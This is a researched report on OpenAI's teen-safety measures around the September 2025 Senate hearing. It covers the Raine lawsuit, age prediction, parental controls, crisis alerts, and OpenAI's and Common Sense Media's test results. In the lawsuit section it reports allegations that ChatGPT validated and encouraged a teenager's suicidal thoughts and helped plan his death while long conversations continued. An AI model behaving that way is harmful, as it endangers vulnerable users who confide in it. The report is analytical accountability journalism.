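# OpenAI's teen safety announcements around the September 2025 Senate hearing on AI chatbots

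## The Senate hearing and what OpenAI promised that day

On the morning of 16 September 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published two posts about how it would treat users under 18. It promised software to estimate whether a user was a minor, a stricter version of ChatGPT for minors, and settings that would let parents limit a teenager's use. That afternoon, a US Senate subcommittee heard three parents describe harm they blamed on chatbots. One of them, Matthew Raine, was suing OpenAI over the death of his son. The company released parental controls on 29 September 2025, age prediction in January 2026, and an expanded teenage version, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026.

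### The hearing

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing as head of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), shows that it ran from 2.47 p.m. to 4.29 p.m. The record also indicates that OpenAI posted before the hearing, because near the end Hawley held up one of the company's posts and said it "came out this morning". Six other senators from both parties attended. A hearing gives members sworn testimony to draw on when they draft bills, though it doesn't change the law. Hawley and the senior Democrat, Richard Durbin of Illinois, both wanted a law that would let families sue AI companies.

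Five witnesses testified. Two mothers, Jane Doe of East Texas and Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, had each sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Doe's son was living in a residential treatment centre. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. Two experts testified after Raine: Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that tests technology for its effects on children, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Only Raine's case concerned ChatGPT. When Hawley asked which companies were worst, Torney named Meta and Character.AI.

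Nobody from an AI company testified. Hawley said he had invited company representatives and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, directly. Some press accounts wrongly placed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the hearing, but the record lists no one from OpenAI. Altman's contribution that day was the post that Hawley held up.

### From April to September 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His father testified that the family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and found his conversations with it only when they got into Adam's phone after his death.

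Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued on 26 August. The same day OpenAI published a post, "Helping people when they need it most", outlining safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easy it is to reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On 2 September OpenAI said parents would get controls within a month and set out a 120-day programme of safety work. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to supply information about the chatbots' effects on children.

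By the day of the hearing, OpenAI faced a lawsuit, a regulator and a Senate subcommittee. Hawley clearly thought the timing of the posts was deliberate. Neither post mentions the hearing, and the second, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), refers to two weeks of widening conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. The hearing cannot account for everything in the posts, since OpenAI had announced most of the parental controls two weeks earlier.

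### The Raine lawsuit

The parents' filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), names three OpenAI companies, Altman, and unnamed employees and investors as defendants. In four of its seven claims, the parents argue that ChatGPT is a faulty product because its design was defective and OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. They plead each point under both strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and negligence, which does. The other three claims are breach of California's unfair competition law, wrongful death, and a survival action, which allows an estate to pursue claims the dead person could have brought.

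The family alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to their lawyers in Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but let them continue because the company put engagement and session length first. They say OpenAI could have stepped in, since it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. Raine also told the senators that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week for GPT-4o, the model his son used.

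OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. In its court response on 25 November 2025, the company called the death a tragedy but argued that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported.

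The two sides disagree less about the transcripts than these statements suggest. Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times over about six months, six times as often as Adam did. He also acknowledged in his written testimony, as Senator Amy Klobuchar pointed out, that ChatGPT referred Adam to a suicide hotline a number of times. Both accounts can be right, and the parties disagree mainly about what caused Adam's death and whether a referral is enough when the conversation then continues.

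In late 2026 that dispute was still open. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped the Raine case with eleven others in the San Francisco Superior Court order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a step OpenAI had supported and Raine had opposed. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a single trial judge took them over. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, also covers his case.

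The families' strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Strict liability applies to products, so the families will lose these claims if OpenAI persuades the court that it provides "a software-based service". National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that courts have reached different conclusions on similar questions. In 2023 a California court found Facebook more like a service. In Garcia's case a federal court in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product, because her claims concerned particular design features. The Raines and the other families make the same kind of claim, though a Florida ruling does not bind a California judge.

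### Altman's argument

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) begins by admitting that some of OpenAI's principles conflict. He then explains how the company prioritizes privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers for different users.

Altman argues for privacy on the grounds that people bring medical and legal problems to chatbots much as they would to a doctor or lawyer, and society treats those professional conversations as privileged. He wants the same protection for conversations with AI and writes that OpenAI is pressing policymakers for it. He also describes security features, then in development, to keep the data private even from OpenAI employees. He allows exceptions for serious misuse, which automated systems will look for. People may review the worst cases: threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, or dangers to society such as a massive cyberattack.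 The comparison with doctors is incomplete, since Altman doesn't take on the professional duties that doctors owe patients in return for their confidence.

He holds that adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". This means treating ChatGPT's default behavior separately from what users can request. For example, it should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks it to.

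Altman's harder example concerns fiction. He writes that, by default, ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult with a story that depicts one. It should not help a teenager with the same request, because OpenAI will train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with minors "even in a creative writing setting".

Altman does not explain why he treats fiction differently for adults and teenagers. One likely reason is that a story can be a cover for a real question, and the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is. If so, OpenAI would be accepting that risk for the sake of adults' freedom, but not with minors. Altman also doesn't say how much detail an adult's story may contain. Read literally, the rule for teenagers would stop ChatGPT from helping a 17-year-old with an essay on *Hamlet*. It also doesn't specify how ChatGPT should respond to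 a teenager who confides suicidal thoughts, where a bare refusal could do harm.

Altman puts safety ahead of both privacy and freedom for teenagers. He explains this in one sentence, saying that the technology is new and powerful and that minors need significant protection. He cites no research, though he mentions talks with experts and expects that not everyone will agree. Few people would dispute the ranking, but it is difficult to apply because OpenAI cannot set different rules for adults and minors without knowing which users are which. To find out, it has to analyse how everyone uses ChatGPT, and perhaps ask some people for identity documents. Altman concedes that this is "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers it worth making. Any adult whom the system mistakes for a minor also loses some freedom until they prove their age.

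By this reasoning, it makes sense to give users the stricter version when their age is in doubt, since an adult restricted by mistake can appeal with proof of age, while a teenager has little reason to appeal being given the adult version. But this default doesn't help when the software classifies a teenager as an adult with high confidence, because that teenager still gets the adult version.

### The promises

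Altman's post gave the reasoning and several of the rules, and the companion post, *Building towards age prediction*, covered the product side. In the two posts, OpenAI committed to the following.

| Promise | What OpenAI undertook | New that day? | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Build a system that estimates from use of ChatGPT whether someone is over or under 18 | Yes | None |
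| Default in case of doubt | Apply the under-18 experience when it is not confident of a user's age or has incomplete information; give adults ways to prove their age | Yes | None |
| Identity checks | Possibly ask for an ID "in some cases or countries" | Yes | None |
| Sexual content | Train ChatGPT not to flirt with minors, even on request; block graphic sexual content for them | Partly: OpenAI had already announced teen-specific rules | None |
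| Suicide and self-harm | Train ChatGPT not to discuss either with minors, including in fiction | Partly, for the same reason | None |
| Contact in an emergency | Try to reach the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts; failing that, contact the authorities if harm is imminent | Partly: OpenAI had already announced alerts to parents | None |
| Linked accounts | Let parents link to the account of a teenager aged 13 or over by email invitation | No | End of September |
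| Guidance of responses | Let parents help guide how ChatGPT responds, based on teen-specific rules | No | End of September |
| Feature settings | Let parents switch off features, including memory and chat history | No | End of September |
| Parental alerts | Notify parents when the system detects acute distress | No | End of September |
| Blackout hours | Let parents set times when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT | Yes | End of September |

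The two posts differ on how OpenAI would respond to emergencies. Altman writes that OpenAI "will" contact the authorities if it cannot reach the parents and harm is imminent, while in the companion post OpenAI writes only that it "may" involve law enforcement. Altman's trigger is suicidal ideation, and the companion post's is "acute distress", which could be broader or narrower depending on how OpenAI defines it. Altman's promise covers any user under 18, whereas the alerts in the companion post are part of the parental controls, which work through a linked account. Neither post explains how OpenAI would find the parents of a teenager who has not linked an account.

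The only deadline in either post was the end of September, for the parental controls. The only new control was blackout hours, later renamed quiet hours. Age prediction, the most ambitious item and the one on which Altman's separate rules for teenagers depend, had no date. OpenAI described it as a "long-term system" and warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. In the meantime, it wrote, parental controls would be the most reliable tool for families. Teenagers whose parents did not set up the controls therefore had no dated promise of new protection.

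## Age prediction and the separate experience for under-18s

In September 2025, OpenAI set no date for age prediction. The company had started the rollout by mid-December and announced it in full on 20 January 2026, in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The rollout covered ChatGPT's consumer plans, and the European Union was due to follow within weeks.

### How the system sorts accounts

Users who give an age between 13 and 17 at sign-up go straight to the under-18 experience without age prediction. Prediction matters for the other accounts, especially those of minors who entered an adult's date of birth.

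For those accounts, a model uses several signals. In January OpenAI named the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, and patterns of use over time. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November 2026, also lists the "general topics you talk about". OpenAI does not disclose how much each signal counts, and it expected to learn from the rollout which ones improve accuracy. The signals could mislead, since a 15-year-old and a maths teacher might both use ChatGPT on weekday evenings to ask about algebra.

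The model uses these signals to estimate whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18. If so, ChatGPT automatically applies the under-18 experience, and the account stays open. The estimate can change, so an account may switch to the under-18 experience after months in the adult version. Its owner then gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age.

Adults placed in the under-18 experience can leave it by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days of the check and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account, so adults with eligible accounts can verify their age if they don't want their habits analysed.

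In January OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the under-18 experience would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. By November it was warning that the availability of verification "varies by account" and that a bug in its phone apps was showing the option to people who could not use it. It still tells adults whose accounts have moved out of the adult version that they can verify their age at any time.

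### What happens in case of doubt

In September 2025 OpenAI promised to default to "the under-18 experience" whenever it was not confident of someone's age or had incomplete information. It repeated the promise in December. In January OpenAI changed the wording to "a safer experience", which may mean the same thing but commits the company to less. *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, OpenAI's table comparing its treatment of adults and teenagers, assigns each group its own experience by default but has no entry for people whose age is uncertain.

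Read strictly, the original promise would require every new adult user to start in the teenage version, because a new account has no history and OpenAI's information about it is therefore incomplete. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this. In Common Sense Media's October 2026 tests, which Harrison Dupré (2026) covered in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, the test accounts registered to adults never moved to teen mode. This also suggests that OpenAI doesn't apply the promise so strictly.

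### Two kinds of error

The system can classify a minor as an adult or an adult as a minor. OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect", but it gives no rate for either error on its help page or in the January post.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same percentage but leaves out "at times", a phrase that suggests the rate varied and may since have changed.

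The Decoder puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week. If the model mistakes 12% of them for adults, 12 million minors get the adult version. But the 12% rate may come from a test sample that doesn't resemble weekly users. The calculation also wrongly assumes that every minor depends on the prediction, when teenagers who give their real age get the under-18 experience anyway. If half of the 100 million did so, and the 12% rate held for the other half, the total would be 6 million. But the rate could well be higher among minors who lie about their age, since the model uses stated age as a signal and theirs is false. The 12 million figure is only a rough indication that the problem involves millions of children.

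A classifier of this kind usually gives each account a score, and the company chooses the cut-off above which it treats the account as a minor's. Some adults use ChatGPT much as teenagers do, so the two groups' scores overlap. OpenAI could catch more minors by lowering the cut-off, but it would also misclassify more adults.

The table shows what might happen. Only the 12% and the 100 million come from press reports. The figure of 800 million adult users, both error rates for adults, and the 6% are invented for illustration.

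| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Minors classed as adults | 12% of 100 million = 12 million | 6% of 100 million = 6 million |
| Adults classed as minors | 5% of 800 million = 40 million | 10% of 800 million = 80 million |
| Minors as a share of everyone classed as a minor | 88 of 128 million = 69% | 94 of 174 million = 54% |

In this example, OpenAI protects another 6 million minors but wrongly places another 40 million adults in the under-18 experience. Adults far outnumber minors, so even a small error rate affects many of them. Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other, while better signals could reduce both.

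OpenAI's promise to default to the teenage version when in doubt means using a low cut-off for treating a user as a minor. The reported 12% has two possible explanations. If OpenAI applied a low cut-off, the model confidently classed those minors as adults, and the signals are weaker than the company's plans require. If it didn't, the company was accepting more missed minors in order to inconvenience fewer adults.

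The system wrongly treated some adults as teenagers. As the feature spread worldwide, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described users who were stuck in the teenage version and felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. These complaints don't show how often the error happens.

### The link with adult mode

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version of ChatGPT contains, and OpenAI planned to add sexual content to it. In October 2025, a month after the Senate hearing, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would get age checks and, eventually, "erotica for verified adults", Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT will now try to predict your age to protect young users*. The planned setting became known as adult mode. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, later said it would launch in the first quarter of 2026, according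 to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content*.

Altman had not warned his staff about the post, The Decoder reported, citing the Journal. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' well-being. When the company briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access them. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

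OpenAI employees' own worries included compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual acts or child sexual abuse. It planned to launch erotica in text only, without images, voice or video.

How much the 12% error matters here depends on whether users must verify their age before they can access erotic chats. Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggests that they would have to show Persona a selfie or an ID first. In that case, a 15-year-old whom the model had wrongly classed as an adult would still face a check. The Decoder's warning that millions of teenagers could reach erotic chats makes sense only if the age prediction alone would give them access.

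Adult mode also complicates OpenAI's choice of cut-off. The more the adult version offers, the worse it is to let a minor in, but the more adults lose when they are shut out. Although OpenAI presented the decision in September 2025 as a matter of safety, it also has a commercial interest in a looser cut-off, since Altman reportedly expected erotic content to bring growth and revenue.

In early March 2026 the company postponed adult mode indefinitely. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The Decoder reported that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay. Six months later there was no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for everyone,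 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### What changes for a teenager

The first version of the under-18 experience was mainly a content filter. From January 2026, it reduced teenagers' exposure to gore and graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, role play that is sexual, romantic or violent, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. OpenAI justified the limits with research on how teenagers differ from adults in judging risk, controlling impulses, resisting peer pressure and managing emotions, but it named no studies.

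The rules for conversation are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. On 18 December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, explained in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). They rest on four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what teenagers can expect. OpenAI linked the principles to its earlier Teen Safety Blueprint, on how AI products should treat young people. The American Psychological Association, whose representative had testified at the Senate hearing, reviewed an early draft of the principles.

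The principles are less strict than Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with minors at all. OpenAI now tells the model to take "extra care" with these subjects, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to turn to someone they trust. If the danger is imminent, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. This is probably an improvement, since it gives ChatGPT a way to respond when a teenager confides in it. The same extra care applies to dangerous activities, drugs, body image, disordered eating, explicit content, romantic role play and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. OpenAI acknowledges that all this is "intended model behavior", so the principles are not evidence of what ChatGPT actually does.

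On 18 August 2026 OpenAI expanded the package and gave it a name in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). There is no new app and no model built only for teenagers. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney, who had testified for Common Sense Media, and his colleague Jenny Radesky describe it as a mode that starts automatically when the user is known or suspected to be a teenager. It therefore still depends on the same age prediction. Torney and Radesky pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well the company detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in.

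Much of what was new in August concerns schoolwork. Study Mode, which already existed, leads a student through a problem with questions and hints. ChatGPT for Teens can now steer users to Study Mode when they seem to want a finished assignment, and teenagers or parents can set Study Hours during which it is on by default. There are also quizzes and interactive diagrams. Torney and Radesky found that in one of OpenAI's own examples, a diagram of the ideal gas law, moving the sliders did not change the other quantities as the law requires.

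OpenAI also tightened the rules on how human ChatGPT may seem. With teenagers, it should never use romantic language, do anything to make them emotionally dependent on it, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. The earlier rules dealt mainly with role play, but these also cover ordinary conversation, where a lonely teenager might come to treat the chatbot as a friend. The teenage version also reminds users to take breaks and to think before uploading private images. Teenagers can still choose a "friendly" style and increase ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Torney and Radesky see a tension between these options and the rules, because a warm voice can affect a teenager even if the chatbot has said it has no feelings.

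Other differences are easier to check. Teenagers see no advertisements on any plan, and OpenAI's browser, Atlas, hides explicit links from their search results by default. But a feature that lets eligible teenagers in the United States connect their Apple Health data and medical records to ChatGPT is also on by default. Connecting records requires permission, and a parent with a linked account can switch the feature off.

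### OpenAI's own test scores

OpenAI first published separate test results for under-18s on 6 August 2026, in *GPT-5.6 – August Updates*, a system card for revised versions of its GPT-5.6 models. A system card is the safety document OpenAI issues with a new model. The tests measure how well the model follows OpenAI's standards for teenagers in difficult conversations drawn from real use, including attempts to get around the rules. A perfect score is 1. The table compares the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which entered ChatGPT that day, with the model they replaced.

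| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Both new models were weakest on eating disorders, where they failed roughly a fifth of the test cases even after a large improvement. OpenAI stresses that this is not the failure rate in everyday use, because it deliberately chose hard cases. The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because OpenAI claims gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content but then writes that it found no statistically significant differences from the older models. It does not give the number of test conversations, so readers cannot judge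 for themselves.

These scores measure how a model behaves when it applies the rules for teenagers, not how often age prediction fails to apply them. The score of 0.987 on self-harm therefore does not apply to a minor classed as an adult.

Long conversations are a separate concern, and a more relevant one to the Raine case, in which the exchanges went on for months. In the same card, OpenAI reports the share of replies that stay within the rules in simulated conversations where an artificial user keeps pressing the model. These tests are not specific to teenagers. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, a statistically significant drop from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI writes that it saw no corresponding increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

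OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the teenage tests, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI credits these gains to building the rules for under-18s into the later stages of Astra's training so that the model would apply them more consistently. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed that month. Sol improved in all six categories and Luna in five, but both did only about as well as their predecessors in the long simulated conversations.

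## Parental controls and alerts to parents

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September 2025, a day before its own deadline.

### Linking the accounts

Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and nothing changes until the other accepts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking also switched on content limits that only the parent could turn off. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has applied similar limits to every account it treats as a minor's, so linking now matters mainly for the settings and the alerts.

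At launch, parents could set quiet hours and switch off voice mode, image generation, and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use details saved from earlier conversations. They could also stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations. OpenAI has since added controls for Study Mode, health data, and web access in ChatGPT Work, which can run code and browse sites.

Most features are on by default, but quiet hours are off. Model training was off by default in OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from about 1 August 2026, but was on by default by late October in the page that replaced it, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

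Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations or follow their activity in real time. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who then loses both the settings and the alerts. The controls therefore depend on the teenager's continuing consent and work less well for one who wants to hide something. OpenAI warned at launch that its safeguards were "not foolproof", and experts told Consumer Reports that teenagers could get around the controls without much difficulty.

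OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families have linked accounts. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls* cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey on parental controls in general, which found that almost half of parents do not use the ones they already have. Use of ChatGPT's controls could well be lower, since the parent needs a ChatGPT account too.

### How an alert reaches a parent

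Automated systems look for signs that a teenager on a linked account may be thinking about self-harm. If they find any, a small team of trained staff reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted that this would cause some false alarms, but thought that was better than not alerting parents.

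The alert gives the type of concern and may list sources of support, but it does not quote the conversation. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, said the aim was to give parents enough information to act while preserving some of the teenager's privacy, according to Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls*. Platformer wrote that sharing the exact words could make things worse in some cases, such as that of a queer teenager whose distress comes partly from an unsupportive family. Parents could ask OpenAI for more details, including the times of the conversations.

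OpenAI later added alerts for other concerns. On 13 July 2026, it added alerts that tell parents when it bans a linked account over violent activity, according to the updated Swedish edition of the launch post, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). In August it announced alerts about eating disorders, which went live on 10 September.

OpenAI still sends these alerts only to linked parents, even with the expanded teenage version of August 2026. This falls short of Altman's promise to try to reach the parents of any suicidal minor.

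OpenAI is further from meeting its promise to contact the authorities. At launch it was still "working on the right process" for reaching emergency services when a life was in danger and no parent answered. That wording remained in the post after the July 2026 update. The October help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves and describes no procedure for OpenAI to do so.

### Tests in the first months

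Geoffrey Fowler published one of the first tests of the parental controls in the Washington Post on 2 October 2025, three days after the launch. Boyle, writing for the film site Movieguide, reported that early on, alerts sometimes took up to 24 hours to arrive or never came, and ChatGPT sometimes made images after a parent had switched image generation off. He did not name the testers, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

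On 23 October, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers and supported the point about delays. In its tests, alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently took more than 24 hours to arrive, which it considered too late in a real crisis. It also found that ChatGPT handled short exchanges well but kept to its limits less reliably in long ones. The group credited OpenAI with meaningful progress but still advised teenagers not to use ChatGPT for emotional support.

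In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, published Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, an evaluation that used a simulated teenager's account. Zhu found that some safeguards worked as intended but raised concerns about age assurance, exposure to risky content, purchases made inside a chat, and delays before restrictions took effect. OpenAI's help page now acknowledges one kind of delay, saying that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations.

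Later tests by companies that sell monitoring software to parents gave opposite results. In January, Nelson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* that repeated, explicit messages from a linked teenage account produced no alerts. In June, AirDroid received alerts within two minutes. Both companies gain when parents distrust ChatGPT's own alerts, so AirDroid's favourable result is more persuasive. A two-minute delay leaves very little time for human review.

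### The October 2026 assessment

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed outside test. The institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August 2026 and the rest between 25 August and 28 September, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. On 7 October it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it fixed the problems.

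The Youth AI Safety Institute's funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, though it claims complete editorial independence in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute's harsh rating gives little sign that this money softened the findings. Fowler now works with the institute, so his article presenting its results, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), is not independent confirmation.

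A year earlier, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. The institute has since merged the two assessments and made its tests more demanding. It says the ratings do not measure how the product changed over the year.

### Why no alerts came

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the main test of alerts. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four fictional teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who was harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures. The parent accounts received no alerts, although OpenAI aims to send them within an hour.

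The institute did get four alerts in its wider testing, which ran for weeks:

| | Before the August launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Linked account | Registered as aged 13 | A different account, also aged 13 |
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Time to arrive | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

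Neither alert after the launch gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the testers continued. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a build-up of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager who first confides in ChatGPT after a year of using it for homework would be no better protected than one with a new account.

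OpenAI offered a simpler explanation, telling the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It also told the Associated Press that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the controls were fully active. A tester who linked two accounts and started typing at once could finish even the longest conversation within that time, so no alert would have gone out, whatever the tester wrote.

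OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the missing alerts, but not all of them. The institute's records show that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The institute does not say how many were in each group, which makes its evidence hard to weigh, because two failures on fully active accounts might be bad luck or a reviewer's judgement, while ten would be hard to excuse. The explanation also doesn't cover the alert that took three days.

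The institute's own theory has problems too, since it rests on four alerts. Its picture of the self-harm alert is dated 28 August, only three days after the second round of testing began, so the account did not have weeks of sensitive history unless testers had used it earlier. The picture of the eating-disorder alert is dated 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts of that kind, so the feature's launch may explain the timing better than the account's history. The institute gives no dates for the test on new accounts, and any conversations about eating disorders in that test before 10 September could not have triggered an alert.

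A missing alert is not always a clear mistake. In one of the invented cases, a girl with suicidal thoughts lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. A reviewer might reasonably hesitate to alert a parent, though doing nothing would also be dangerous. OpenAI doesn't explain what its reviewers do in such a case.

Even if OpenAI is right about the activation delay, it had not told parents about it. The August help page did not mention a delay, and OpenAI added this information to its guidance only after the institute had shown it a draft of the assessment. A parent who linked accounts after a frightening incident would have had no reason to suspect that the alerts were not yet working.

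Some smaller products already meet the standard the institute sets for OpenAI. When the institute's testers made similar disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

Besides alerting parents, ChatGPT can refer a teenager to a hotline or a doctor. For these referrals, the institute could compare replies to the same prompts before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had marked 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts in advance as needing a crisis resource. The table shows how often the replies to those 201 prompts contained each kind of help.

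| What the reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the new version's 74% referral rate. But ChatGPT already missed 23% before the launch, a difference of about six prompts, so the new version did not create this weakness.

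Hotline referrals fell more, by about 20 prompts, and the change varied by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them, according to the psychiatrists.

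ChatGPT for Teens may not have caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that any change to the underlying model would have affected the comparison. OpenAI revised its GPT-5.6 models on 6 August, late in the first round of testing, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second. The changes affect teenagers whatever the cause, but the claim that the new mode made things worse holds only if the mode caused them.

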